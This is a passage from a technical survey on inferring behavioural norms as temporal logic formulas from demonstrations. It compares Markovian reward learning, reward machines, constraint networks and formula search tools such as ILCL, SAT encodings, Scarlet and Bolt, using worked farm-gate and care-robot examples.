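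The proof works only because the robot in history B has already made a mistake. Kasenberg and colleagues write that the state does not contain the patient's last signal, except at the step when it occurs. But if the robot has complied so far, *careGiven* contains that signal. A robot that starts without giving care, obeys every signal and otherwise repeats its last action will satisfy the norm indefinitely with no other memory. In this example, the robot needs memory if it sometimes makes mistakes, or if the designer removes *careGiven* from the state.

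Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a Markovian reward can produce the behaviour of any deterministic policy that depends only on the present state. One such reward gives 1 for the action the policy would choose and 0 for any other. A reward of 1 for obeying a signal, or for repeating the last action when there is no signal, would therefore be enough for the care robot.

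### What the 2018 comparison tested

Kasenberg and colleagues ran 500 trials. In each, a planner that had the formula produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, and a standard IRL algorithm inferred a reward function from them. In every trial, the agent that followed the inferred reward took the wrong action in 30% to 70% of steps.

The cause is probably narrower than the one the paper gives. The algorithm's reward function had six features, one for each possible state, and none for actions. The robot's action changes only whether *careGiven* is true at the next step, not the signals. The agent therefore does best by always giving care, whatever the patient has just said, if the inferred reward is higher on average for states in which *careGiven* is true, and by never giving care if it is lower. Either agent would be wrong about half the time, as the agents in the test were. The result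 shows that a reward on states alone cannot represent the behaviour, but a Markovian reward on states and actions could have.

The test also does not show that norm inference would have found the formula, because nobody ran the search. Kasenberg and colleagues expected the search to be slow. The formula has 15 symbols, three times as many as the CleaningWorld norm that the same search never returned.

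In a reverse test, norm inference was run on demonstrators that had no norms. Each cell of a 4-by-4 grid had a random reward, and one move in five went in the wrong direction. In each of 50 trials, the learner saw 30 demonstrations of 30 steps by an agent that maximised reward. It inferred norms from propositions such as "the agent is in this cell" and then planned to obey them. In many cases, it earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator.

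The paper presents the two tests as a wager in which looking for norms does little harm if the demonstrator has none, whereas looking for rewards can fail badly if the demonstrator follows one. The grid was an easy test of the first claim, though, because the best plan in such a grid is usually to find a cell with a high reward and stay near it, and a very short formula can describe that.

### Tasks that no Markovian reward captures

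Markovian rewards cannot express some tasks. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a task as a set of acceptable policies and ask whether some reward makes all of them optimal and no others. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and it can be adapted to the farm. Suppose the farmer lets people take a shortcut on the way out or on the way back, but not both. Three of the four possible policies are acceptable. If a reward makes all three optimal, the shortcut must be exactly as good as the lane in each direction. Taking the shortcut both ways, which the farmer forbids, is then optimal too.

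The task becomes expressible if the acceptable policies need only score higher than the unacceptable one. A penalty of 1 for each use of the shortcut is then enough, because the acceptable policies score 0 or −1 and the unacceptable one scores −2. An agent that maximises this reward complies with the farmer's rule, but it never takes the shortcut, even though the rule allows one use.

Skalse and Abate argue that a reward should rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. Markovian rewards fail much more often by this standard. One objective they examine is to reach a set level of one reward and then maximise another, which resembles pursuing a goal within the limits of a norm. Apart from degenerate cases, no single Markovian reward ranks policies in this order. This supports keeping the constraint separate from the reward, as ICRL does,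 although ICRL's constraint is still Markovian. Another objective is to maximise the smaller of two totals. An agent that shares food fairly between two neighbours has such a goal, and whom it should serve next may depend on how much each has already received.

### Adding the missing fact to the state

One reply to the consent example is to add the patient's current wishes to the state as a yes-or-no fact. This makes the problem Markovian, so ordinary IRL can handle it. Kasenberg and colleagues anticipate this reply and distinguish three ways to implement it.

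Two of these approaches have the same problems as in Kasenberg's rent example. Designers who choose in advance which facts to record must almost know the norm already, and recording the agent's entire history is intractable. In the consent example, thirty steps allow about 2 × 10¹⁴ different sequences of signals, although remembering the last signal is enough. Abel and colleagues also doubt that rewards over whole histories are a reasonable target for learning.

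The remaining option is a learner that discovers which facts to remember as it learns. Norm inference does this through the automaton of each candidate formula. Kasenberg and colleagues concede that other mechanisms could do the same, such as the hidden state of a recurrent neural network, a vector of numbers that the network updates at every step. They caution that nobody could interpret this vector, which may make it unsuitable for ethics.

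Reward learners have since acquired such mechanisms. A reward machine is an automaton that gives a reward at each transition, so the reward can depend on the past. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer reward machines from expert behaviour alone. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, turn the argument about the two histories into an algorithm. If an agent chooses differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must have left its memory in different states. The algorithm collects all such pairs of histories and looks for the smallest automaton that reaches different states after the two histories in each pair. On a grid of 16 cells, where a robot patrolled four rooms in a fixed order, it recovered the true machine from histories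 of up to six steps. The solver took less than a second to handle the 7,264 pairs.

That program was given the room each cell belonged to. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) withholds this information, so the learner has to find the propositions as well as the memory. It succeeded on the same patrol task, but used 414 million pairs, which took up nearly 25 gigabytes, and ran for about two hours. A version that chose which histories to ask about needed 292,000 pairs and just under an hour. Both versions require the agent's exact action probabilities after each history, whereas real demonstrations provide only estimates.

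The method can detect a difference in memory only if that difference changes what the agent does. In one of the 2025 experiments, a robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. Once the robot had either finished or broken the rule, it acted at random, so the two outcomes looked the same. The program found more than 1,000 machines with four memory states that fitted the behaviour. It also found one that fitted with only three states, too few to represent the true rule. This is a serious gap for norm inference, because a learner may be unable to tell a violator from someone who complied if both behave alike afterwards.

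Human demonstrators cause the opposite problem. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls human experts "inevitably non-Markovian", because they draw on earlier actions, latent preferences and other unrecorded information even when they try not to. A person who acts differently in the same recorded state may be following a norm about the past, or may have noticed something the recording left out. The two-histories test could therefore add memory states for which no norm exists when it is applied to such data.

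### Networks with memory

Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, built the kind of recurrent network that Kasenberg and colleagues had in mind. At each step, the network combines the state and action with a vector summarising all earlier steps, estimates the probability that the current step is safe, and updates the vector. As in ICRL, the method multiplies the probabilities for all the steps together, but each probability can now depend on earlier steps.

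Low and Kumar used nine control tasks. In some, a simulated robot had to keep its average speed over the last 50 steps below a limit. In others, it could spend no more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. The network classified trajectories as safe or unsafe with 97% to 99% accuracy. Rules about averages over a sliding window are awkward to write in LTL, so the network may be a more convenient way to express them.

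However, the network learned from labels, not from demonstrations. It trained on about 400,000 trajectories per task, which a script containing the true rule had labelled safe or unsafe. This is much easier than inferring a norm from people who obey it. The policy also received the summary vector as input. Without it, policies complied less well in three tasks but still performed decently in most. Low and Kumar suggest that a policy can partly infer the history from the present state, as the care robot can from its own last action.

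Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, come closer to inferring norms from demonstrations. They used hospital records of patients with sepsis, in which physicians gave different doses of a blood-pressure drug to patients in the same recorded state. Their constraint learner is a transformer, a network that can take every earlier step of a treatment into account when it scores the current one. To obtain examples of bad treatment without harming anyone, they trained a second model on the records and used it to generate treatments with unrealistically high rewards, assuming that these would break the physicians' constraints.

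A policy trained under the learned constraint never recommended a dose above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, a level associated with higher mortality, or a change of more than 0.75 between two steps. A standard reinforcement learner made such a change in 21% of its recommendations, and the physicians in 2.45%. But the constrained policy's highest dose was 0.11, near the bottom of the typical range of 0.1 to 0.2, so it may have learned to give very little of the drug instead of learning the physicians' rule.

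Fang and colleagues' main performance measure does not settle whether norms require memory of the past. They take equal numbers of patients who survived and who died, and count the survivors among the half whose actual doses were closest to the policy's recommendations. A policy unrelated to survival would score about 50%. For the blood-pressure drug, the transformer constraint scored 65.2%, but a policy that never gave the drug scored 59.85%, so recommending low doses seems to raise the score. Removing the layer that weighs key moments in the history reduced the score to 62.5%, about the same as with no constraint. However, the rest of the transformer still had access to earlier steps, so this does not isolate the effect of memory. The physicians' true norms are also unknown, so the learned constraint cannot be compared with them.

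### A formula search combined with a neural policy

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) provides the most direct test of whether temporal logic helps. ILCL, short for inverse logic-constraint learning, alternates between searching for a temporal formula and training a neural policy. Its propositions compare a measurement with a threshold that the program tunes itself, as in "the distance to the red region is more than 0.2".

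ILCL uses a genetic program, similar to the one Kasenberg and Scheutz used, to search for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that as many trajectories as possible from earlier policies violate. The search penalizes longer formulas. ILCL then trains a neural policy to maximize reward while obeying the best formula, adds that policy's trajectories to the earlier ones, and repeats the search. Finally, it keeps the formula whose policy acts most like the demonstrator.

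This resembles the alternation in ICRL, with a formula in place of the constraint network. It also replaces the random behaviour used for comparison in CleaningWorld. A policy trained for reward will exploit any loophole in the current formula, and the search uses the resulting trajectories to determine what to rule out next. Violation cost has one advantage in that it tolerates unavoidable violations, whereas in ILCL a formula scores zero if even one demonstration breaks it.

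ILCL trains the policy in the product MDP, with the automaton's state as an extra input. The program evaluates the formula only at the end of an episode, so the policy gets little guidance on which step went wrong. ILCL therefore measures how badly the trajectory failed and spreads the cost evenly over its steps. A step that often appears in bad trajectories gradually acquires a high average cost.

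Cho and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. The table's last column shows how often a policy broke the true norm in runs that satisfied an example learned formula.

| Task | True norm | Demonstrations | True norm broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 of 25 steps | 1.3% |
| Navigation 2 | visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 of 25 steps | 18.5% |
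| Wiping | press on the surface between two points and nowhere else | 100 of 50 steps | 0% |
| Peg insertion | keep the peg against the hole once it tilts past a set angle, and against the gripper until it is in | 100 of 30 steps | 11.2% |

The learned formulas were close to the true ones but not always easy to read. For the second navigation task, the true norm is F(*red* ∧ F(*green* ∧ F *blue*)), and ILCL returned ((F *blue*) U *green*) U *red*. The learned formula enforces the same order except in edge cases, such as an agent that starts in the red region, but few supervisors would see that at a glance.

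Cho and colleagues compared ILCL with five neural methods: the original ICRL method, two later constraint learners, and two hierarchical imitation learners, which divide a task into stages with a separate sub-policy for each. ILCL had the lowest violation rate in all four training environments, although its rate was 32.5% in the first navigation task. They then tested the learned constraints in new environments with larger maps, wavy surfaces, and holes tilted by up to 90 degrees instead of 10. The neural methods broke the true norm in more than 85.9% of episodes, except for one hierarchical learner in the wiping task, which had a modest violation rate but often got stuck at the start and earned little reward.

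ILCL's violation rate on the peg task in new environments was 63.3%. Most of these failures probably came from the policy, not the formula, since the violation rate was only 11.2% when the policy satisfied the example formula in the table. Cho and colleagues explain that the training method weighs a penalty for violating the constraint against reward, so the policy sometimes violates it in unfamiliar settings. They add that most violations were slight, and that a single bad step counts as a failed episode. They also had a real robot arm insert a peg into holes at three new angles, after four hours of training for each, but give no violation rate for these trials.

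The comparison was uneven. The three constraint learners are Markovian by design, so they could not have represented the navigation norms however long they trained. The hierarchical learners can represent stages to some extent, but they had to infer the reward as well as the constraint. None of the five was a constraint learner with recurrent or transformer memory. The experiment is good evidence that a learner needs memory for norms like these, but it does not show that formulas are better than networks with memory.

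Lack of memory does not explain all the baselines' failures either. The wiping norm, as Cho and colleagues describe it, depends on where the roller is and how hard it presses, and the state contains both. A Markovian constraint should therefore be able to represent the norm at least approximately, yet the Markovian learners failed on it too. A further test could give these learners ILCL's automaton state as an extra input, to separate the benefit of memory from the benefit of the formula search.

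All the methods received the features that appear in the true norm, and the hierarchical learners received some extra ones for the reward. This kept the comparison fair but made the task easier for every method. ILCL's initial population can include a formula for every pair of measurements, so its size grows with the square of the number of measurements. The 22 measurements in the peg task would produce about 4,000 starting formulas, so the program uses only a subset of the measurements.

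### What memory costs

A short formula can require a very large automaton. In the worst case, the number of states in a deterministic automaton grows doubly exponentially with the size of the formula, roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For example, suppose a farm issues numbered passes and has a rule that the pass shown on leaving must be one that somebody showed on arriving. The recording ends at the first departure. Five yes-or-no facts, b₁ to b₅, are enough to write a number from 0 to 31, and with ↔ for "if and only if" the rule is

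F(*arrive* ∧ (b₁ ↔ F(*leave* ∧ b₁)) ∧ … ∧ (b₅ ↔ F(*leave* ∧ b₅)))

This formula has 37 symbols. To check it step by step, the automaton must track which of the 32 numbers have appeared so far, and there are 2³² possible sets, more than four billion. A sixth fact would add seven symbols and square the number of states. Everyday norms usually need far fewer states. The gate norm needs two or three, and the consent norm, which has 15 symbols, needs only a handful.

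Large numbers of simple norms are a more likely problem. If an agent has to follow 20 independent norms and each requires it to remember one yes-or-no fact, their automata have 2²⁰ joint states, or about a million. Combined with the farm's 20,000 states, this gives a product MDP with about 21 billion states, too many for a program that has to list them all. A neural policy could take the 20 facts as extra inputs without listing the combinations, but it would still have to learn how to act in enough of them.

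LTL cannot express some norms that need very little memory, such as "every fourth visitor must sweep the yard". An automaton with four states can keep count by returning to the start after each fourth visitor. LTL can express a rule about the fourth visitor of the day, but it cannot count modulo a number, so no formula covers every fourth visitor indefinitely. A program that searches only LTL formulas will never find this norm, but one that searches directly for automata or reward machines could.

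Other norms concern what an agent could have done. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be able to return to the start", and prove that Markovian rewards typically cannot express such tasks. More memory would not help, because a trace records only what happened. Two agents may leave identical traces even though only one of them could have returned at every point. An LTL formula can distinguish them only if the designer has added "return possible" as a proposition.

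## How hard it is to search for a formula

Kasenberg and Scheutz's learner and ILCL both search for formulas with a genetic program, which tries only some of the possible formulas and may miss the best one. To guarantee that a formula is the smallest that fits, a program has to rule out every smaller one, and the number of smaller formulas grows very quickly with the formula's size.

### Counting the formulas

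Take a language with five propositions, four operators that apply to one formula (¬, X, F and G) and three that join two formulas (∧, ∨ and U). A formula of size 1 is a single proposition, so there are five. A formula of size k + 1 either puts one of the four operators in front of a formula of size k, or joins two formulas whose sizes add up to k. If N(k) is the number of formulas of size k, then

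N(1) = 5

N(k + 1) = 4 N(k) + 3 Σ N(i) N(j)

where the sum covers all sizes i and j, each at least 1, with i + j = k. For size 3 this gives 4 × 20 + 3 × 5 × 5 = 155.

| Size | Number of formulas |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 155 |
| 4 | 1,220 |
| 5 | 10,730 |
| 6 | 98,120 |
| 7 | 932,855 |
| 8 | 9,097,220 |
| 15 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |

Each extra symbol multiplies the number of formulas by almost ten, and for long formulas the factor approaches 11.7. A program that checked a million formulas per second would take nine seconds to check those of size 8, but more than three and a half years for those of size 15, the size of the consent norm. Extra propositions also increase the number. With 20 of them instead of five, there are 3.7 million formulas of size 6.

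Many of these formulas are redundant. For example, F F *close* means the same as F *close*, and swapping the two sides of ∧ doesn't change a formula's meaning. Much of the progress in this field has come from finding ways to skip such duplicates.

### What the complexity results say

Theorists ask whether there is a formula of size at most k that every good trace satisfies and every bad trace violates. Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, prove that this problem is NP-complete for LTL, whichever binary operators the language includes, as long as a formula may use any number of them. The corresponding problem for conditional norms is also NP-complete.

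*Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) proves that finding the smallest formula that separates good traces from bad ones is NP-hard in a language with F and ∨ but without negation. Suppose a farm has four gates. In the good traces, one walker passed gates 1 and 2, another passed gates 2 and 3, and a third passed gates 3 and 4. In the bad trace, the walker passed no gate. The formula F(*gate 2* ∨ *gate 3*) separates them. A formula of this kind that names m gates has 2m symbols, and the paper proves that no other formula in the language can be shorter than the best of these. Finding the smallest formula therefore means finding the fewest gates such that every walker in a good trace passed at least one. This is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete.

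If the number of gates is fixed, a program can try every set of gates, and the problem becomes easy. Mascle and colleagues classify every language built from F, G, X, ∧ and ∨ by how hard the problem is. With a fixed set of possible events, it takes polynomial time unless the language contains X with ∧, X with ∨, F with ∧, or G with ∨. Any of these pairs makes it NP-complete, even with only two or three possible events. Ordinary norms need such pairs. "Open the gate and later close it" combines F with ∧, and "whenever this happens, that must hold" combines G with ∨ once the implication is rewritten using ∨.

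Fixing the number of binary operators in advance also makes the problem easy. Bordais and colleagues show that LTL learning then takes polynomial time, though this can still be too long in practice. The gate norm needs two binary operators and the consent norm five, so a low limit would still allow many everyday norms.

All these results are about small formulas. Without a limit on size, a program can list the first difference between each good trace and each bad one. For walkers A and B, the first difference is at step 4, which gives the formula X X X *close*, meaning "close the gate at the fourth step". This fits both records, but it would reject a slower walker who closed the gate at the fifth step. With 100 good and 100 bad traces, the program might have to join 10,000 such statements, and it would only have memorised the examples.

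NP-completeness is also a poor guide to how long a typical search takes, because the proofs rely on inputs built to encode a puzzle, and nobody has shown that recordings of people following norms resemble those inputs. The size of the norm affects the search time more than the amount of data does. The simplest algorithm that Mascle and colleagues describe, which tries every formula in order of size, takes time exponential in the size of the formula but only proportional to the number and length of the traces. The gate norm has seven symbols however many visits a camera records. The search may therefore be quick for short norms, but only experiments can show how short they have to be.

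### Turning the search into a logic puzzle

*Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) uses a SAT solver for the search, a program that looks for values of yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions. Satisfiability (SAT) is NP-complete too, but solvers can often handle millions of variables. The learner checks whether any formula of size 1 fits the traces, then any of size 2, and so on, so the first formula it finds is a smallest one. Size means the number of distinct subformulas.

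To ask about size n, the learner describes an unknown formula with n numbered nodes, using three groups of variables:

- whether node i carries a given operator or proposition
- whether node j is the left or right child of node i
- whether the part of the formula below node i holds at step t of a given trace

The conditions require every node to have exactly one label and every child to have a lower number than its parent. They also enforce the meaning of each operator. For example, if node 5 is labelled ¬ and its child is node 3, exactly one of the two must hold at each step. Finally, the top node must hold at the first step of every good trace and fail at the first step of every bad one.

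The gate norm needs only 189 variables. With seven nodes, three propositions and the eight operators that Neider and Gavran use, 77 variables encode labels and 42 encode children. Walkers A and B add 70 for the truth of each node at each step. The list of conditions grows faster than the number of variables, in the worst case with the cube of the formula's size and the cube of each trace's length.

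Neider and Gavran tested the program on 192 samples generated from common LTL patterns. Each sample had 50 to 5,000 short traces and included one irrelevant proposition. The program often ran out of time when a sample had more than about 2,000 traces, so they wrote a second version that runs the solver on small subsets of the traces and combines the resulting formulas in a decision tree. With its default settings, this version finished on all 192 samples. Its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as the smallest ones, although about 70% were the same size.

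### Scarlet and formulas that fix an order

A general-purpose solver cannot exploit the structure of temporal formulas. *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) introduces Scarlet, a search algorithm designed for these formulas. It leaves out the until operator to make the search faster.

Their example is a robot that empties office bins. In the good trace, it visits the office and then the rubbish container. In one bad trace, it goes to the container first, and in two others it visits them in the right order but crosses a wet area. Scarlet first searches for "directed" formulas, which list events in a fixed order, such as F(*office* ∧ F X *container*). This formula rules out the first bad trace. G ¬*wet* rules out the other two, so joining the two formulas with ∧ separates the good trace from all three bad ones.

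Scarlet builds directed formulas one event at a time. For each formula and trace, it stores the steps at which the formula's last event could have occurred. To add another event, it searches only after those steps, without rechecking the whole formula. Swapping the good and bad traces and negating the results produces "always" rules.

A greedy procedure then combines the formulas. It gives each one the score

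score = number of traces classified correctly / (√size + 1)

and joins the five with the highest scores to the others, using ∧ and ∨, until a combination separates all the traces. Scarlet reports the first separating formula it finds and keeps looking for smaller ones. A user who stops it early therefore usually has an answer, whereas the SAT-based program has nothing to show until it finishes.

Raha and colleagues prove that combinations of directed formulas can express everything expressible with F, X, ∧ and ∨. But Scarlet is guaranteed to find a separating formula only if one exists that does not nest F and G. The gate norm uses until, and even the simpler related formula G(*open* → F *close*) has an F inside a G. Scarlet may still find a formula that fits a particular set of visits to the farm, but that formula would not be the gate norm.

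### Formulas as rows of bits

In 2024, Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger returned to trying every formula in order of size, this time including formulas with the until operator. They ran the search on a graphics processor (GPU), which performs many simple operations at once. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) explains the two ideas that make this feasible.

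One method is to store the truth of a formula along a trace as a row of bits, with a 1 at every step from which the formula holds. The program can then compute the row for a longer formula from the rows of its parts in a few machine operations. "Not", "and" and "or" work bit by bit, and X shifts the row one place to the left, adding a 0 at the end. For F, the program shifts the row by 1, 2, 4 and so on, using "or" after each shift to combine the shifted row with the one before it. Walker A closes the gate at step 4, so the row for *close* is 00010. Shifting it by one and combining gives 00110, and shifting that by two and combining gives 11110, the row for F *close*. A trace of 64 steps needs only six shifts. Until works in a similar way.

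Here is the gate norm on the traces of walkers A and B.

| Formula | Walker A | Walker B |
|---|---|---|
| *open* | 01000 | 01000 |
| *close* | 00010 | 00000 |
| *leave* | 00001 | 00001 |
| ¬*leave* | 11110 | 11110 |
| ¬*leave* U *close* | 11110 | 00000 |
| *open* → (¬*leave* U *close*) | 11111 | 10111 |
| G(*open* → (¬*leave* U *close*)) | 11111 | 00111 |

The first bit of each row is the verdict on the whole trace, so the last line shows that A complied and B did not.

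The other idea is to keep only one of the formulas that behave alike on the traces. F *close* has the rows 11110 and 00000, the same as ¬*leave* U *close*. Any longer formula built from one of them will have the same rows as the matching formula built from the other, so the program needs to keep only the shorter one. The two traces have ten bits in total, so at most 1,024 formulas can have different rows, compared with the nine million formulas of size 8 in the earlier count. The program can still find a smallest consistent formula. But with only these two visits it would never build the gate norm, because it would have replaced the until part with F *close*. A third trace, of someone who leaves and closes the gate later, would give the two formulas different rows.

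Larger samples reduce the savings. With 200 traces of 64 steps each, each formula needs 12,800 bits, so it takes up more memory and is less likely to match another formula on every bit. When the search can go no further, the GPU program splits the traces into smaller groups, finds a formula for each and joins the results with ∧ or ∨. This always produces a consistent formula if one exists, but not necessarily a small one.

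### Bolt

Bathie and colleagues wrote Bolt, a program for ordinary processors that enumerates formulas in the same way up to size 8. It then stops adding temporal operators and uses only ∧ and ∨ to combine the formulas it already has, a task known as Boolean set cover.

Once Bolt stops adding temporal operators, the rest of the search takes much less computation. Only the first bit of each row matters, so a formula takes up one bit per trace instead of one per step. Many formulas that differed only at later steps are now identical. In a sample of 780 tasks, this reduced the number of formulas by an average factor of 3.5. Bolt also drops a formula if another of the same size or smaller correctly classifies every trace that it does. Comparing every pair would take too long, so Bolt compares each formula only with the few most accurate ones of each size.

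Boolean set cover is also NP-complete, so Bolt does not search exhaustively. In the published tests, it kept the 100 most accurate combinations of each size. If no combination up to size 70 separated the traces, it split the sample as the GPU program does.

The consent norm shows why this division of labour can help. "Always (A and B)" means the same as "always A, and always B", so the 15-symbol norm can be split into two rules of seven and eight symbols. A program that finds each rule separately searches millions of formulas instead of a hundred trillion. However, the longer rule only just fits the eight-symbol limit, and it grows to nine symbols if the language has no arrow and the rule must be written with "not" and "or".

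Bathie and colleagues assembled 15,595 test tasks with traces of 16, 32 or 64 steps, and usually 5, 20 or 100 traces in each class. Each program had 60 seconds per task. Bolt solved 14,374 tasks (92%) and Scarlet 11,468 (74%). Bolt was more than 100 times as fast on over 70% of the tasks, and its formula was no larger than Scarlet's in 98% of cases.

| Formulas behind the traces | Tasks | Solved by Bolt | Solved by Scarlet |
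|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns common in practice | 81 | 81 | 74 |
| Random formulas joined by "and" | 8,172 | 8,074 | 7,549 |
| Random mixtures of "and" and "or" | 1,499 | 1,440 | 771 |
| Nested untils, a U (b U (c …)) | 2,160 | 2,160 | 1,188 |
| Events in a fixed order | 1,256 | 1,182 | 532 |
| Events in any order | 1,800 | 1,082 | 1,304 |
| One good trace, with bad traces that differ in a few bits | 500 | 304 | 3 |
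| Counters and the game Nim | 127 | 51 | 47 |

More than half the tasks come from formulas joined by "and", which suit Bolt's method. Without these tasks, Bolt's success rate falls to 85% and Scarlet's to 53%, so Bolt's lead does not depend on them. Bolt solved about three fifths of the tasks with near-identical traces, which are probably the most relevant to norms because a violation may differ from compliance in a single fact, as with walkers A and B. Most of the counter and Nim tasks were solved by neither program.

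The GPU program cannot process traces of 64 steps or more, so it can be compared with Bolt on only 11,038 tasks. The GPU program solved 10,948 of these (99%) and Bolt solved 10,259 (93%), in about the same average time. Exhaustive search on parallel hardware is therefore still somewhat more reliable on shorter traces. Bathie and colleagues expect their method to run well on a GPU too, but have not yet tried it.

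### From benchmark traces to norms

To solve a task in this benchmark, a program only has to find a formula that fits the traces, even if a different formula generated them. The difference matters most for small samples, which a short formula may well fit by coincidence. Ten traces can be labelled good or bad in only 1,024 ways, while five propositions already give 10,730 formulas of size 5. Raha and colleagues note that a much smaller formula than the one used to generate a random sample can often separate its traces. Bolt's 92% therefore measures how often its search finishes, and the share of tasks where it finds the right rule may be lower.

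The tasks also supply correct labels, examples of violations and a list of suitable propositions, which a norm learner usually lacks. The speed of these programs depends on the labels, because checking a formula against labelled traces takes only a few bit operations. Kasenberg and Scheutz's learner had no labels, so it had to compare each formula with random behaviour, and bit vectors do not speed up that calculation. It also could not safely discard formulas that behave alike, since two formulas may agree at every step of the demonstrations and still differ in how often a random agent violates them.

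A learner could use the faster programs if it generated its own negative examples. ILCL does something similar by treating the trajectories of earlier policies as behaviour for the formula to exclude. Simulated random behaviour could serve the same purpose, but some of it would comply with the norm by chance and be mislabelled as a violation.

### Wrong labels and missing violations

Neider and Roy describe Gaglione and colleagues' version of the SAT method, which handles noisy labels. It uses MaxSAT, in which the solver must satisfy some conditions and satisfies as many of the others as it can. The formula must follow the rules of LTL syntax, but agreement with each label is optional. The program then looks for a small formula that misclassifies as few traces as possible, or no more than a set share. Scarlet can also accept a formula once its error falls below a threshold. Graph neural networks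 can also learn formulas from noisy traces, but they don't guarantee that the result fits.

When people mostly comply with a norm, a learner that tolerates some errors can miss it. If 4% of recorded visits are violations and the learner tolerates 5% errors, it can accept the formula "true", which permits every visit and so misclassifies only the violations. To rule this formula out, a designer has to set the threshold below the share of violations, but the threshold also has to be high enough to allow for wrong labels. No threshold does both if wrong labels outnumber violations.

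With only good traces, the learner can look for the strictest formula up to a given size that fits them. Neider and Roy describe a program that does this. It finds a formula that fits the good traces, then checks whether a stricter one within the size limit also fits. If so, it generates a trace that the current formula wrongly allows, adds it to the sample as a bad example and searches again. It stops when no stricter formula within the limit fits.

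The size limit then largely determines the norm. The strictest formula may miss part of the rule if the limit is low, and can forbid everything except the recorded visits if the limit is very high. A method by Chou and colleagues instead uses the cost of the demonstrated behaviour to narrow the choice of formula, but it needs a cost function for each application.

Faulty recordings are harder to handle than wrong labels. Fahim and colleagues consider every trace that could lie behind an observed one, and the number of possible traces grows quickly with the number of errors allowed. A visit to the farm has five steps with three propositions each, which makes 15 yes-or-no facts. Allowing one error gives 16 possible traces, allowing two gives 121 and allowing four gives 1,941. The solver has a variable for each possible trace that decides whether the formula must fit that trace. For each observed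 trace, the solver must select at least one of the possible traces behind it or count the whole group as an error.

Their tests avoided the largest numbers by confining the errors to one proposition and a few known steps, but the program did not recover the full rule in any of ten tests. In one example, the true rule was that if a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three out of four tests, the program returned G(*air conditioning* → *occupied*), which forbids cooling empty rooms but does not require cooling occupied ones. These searches took between 7 and 27 seconds, while a simpler MaxSAT program with the same background knowledge took less than three seconds and returned similar formulas in some cases. Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary. The program was allowed to misclassify up to a quarter of the groups, which may partly explain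 why it did not recover the full rule.

### Asking about possible behaviour

A learner that can ask questions can distinguish between candidate rules without waiting for a visit that separates them. If it cannot decide between the gate norm and G(*open* → F *close*), it can describe a walker who leaves and closes the gate later, and ask whether that would be acceptable. Either answer eliminates one of the two rules without anyone having to break the norm.

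*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) presents a learner that starts with ten labelled traces and lists every formula up to a given size that fits them. It then compares its current best guess with another formula from the list and looks for a trace on which they disagree. It asks a teacher to label that trace, so the teacher never has to read a formula. The learner then removes every formula that gets the trace wrong, not just one of the two it compared. If no trace can distinguish the two, they are equivalent, and the learner drops the second without asking the teacher.

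The tests used 36 target formulas of two to seven symbols, 20 with no restriction on the traces and 16 in small simulated worlds of 62 to 154 states. When the learner compared its guess with every remaining rival formula, it identified the target or an equivalent formula in every run. Including the initial sample, it needed on average 16.2 labelled traces without restrictions and 12.5 in the simulated worlds.

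As the target formula gets longer, the number of questions grows much more slowly than the amount of computation. If each answer halves the list of candidates, 22 answers are enough to reduce 5.1 million formulas, the most the program generated for a target of seven symbols, to about one. Going from six to seven symbols raised the average number of labelled traces from 18.6 to 20.9, but the running time rose from one second to eight. The learner knew the size of the target to within one symbol. When the limit was raised by one symbol in a trial, it generated 31 million formulas and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory. A version based on a SAT solver used much less memory but finished only two of eight such runs within ten minutes, because it had to exclude every possible encoding of each formula.

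In the simulated worlds, a version that stopped after comparing only three rivals needed about two to four fewer labelled traces on average, but it often ended with the wrong formula. Random tests rarely exposed the mistake. Roy and Huang checked 135 wrong formulas against random behaviour in the worlds where the learner had produced them. Sixty tests found errors in three of the formulas, and 300 tests found errors in 21. A formula can therefore agree with almost all random behaviour and still be wrong about the rare situations the norm is meant to govern.

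The guarantee for the simulated worlds covers only traces that can occur there. In a taxi world, "reach the goal" and "pick up the passenger and then reach the goal" count as equivalent, because the taxi cannot complete a delivery without a passenger. The learner returned the exact target formula in only 30 of 80 runs. As in CleaningWorld, it could learn a rule that works in one environment and fails in another. Asking the teacher about events that cannot happen in the current environment would remove the ambiguity, if the teacher can understand the question.

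The learner can also request a hint about the kind of rule involved, for example whether something required is missing or events happen in the wrong order. When the learner used correct hints to narrow the search, it needed up to 16% fewer labelled traces. Incorrect hints used in the same way reduced the success rate from 100% to between 54% and 74%. Incorrect hints did no harm when the learner used them only to decide which rivals to compare first.

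The teacher in these experiments was a program that held the target formula and always labelled traces correctly. A farmer might not have thought about someone who leaves and comes back to close the gate, or might answer according to how much damage the sheep would do. Because the learner permanently removes every formula that disagrees with a label, one mistaken answer eliminates the true norm. Roy and Huang leave noisy labels and tests with people to future work.

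## The case for combining networks with rules

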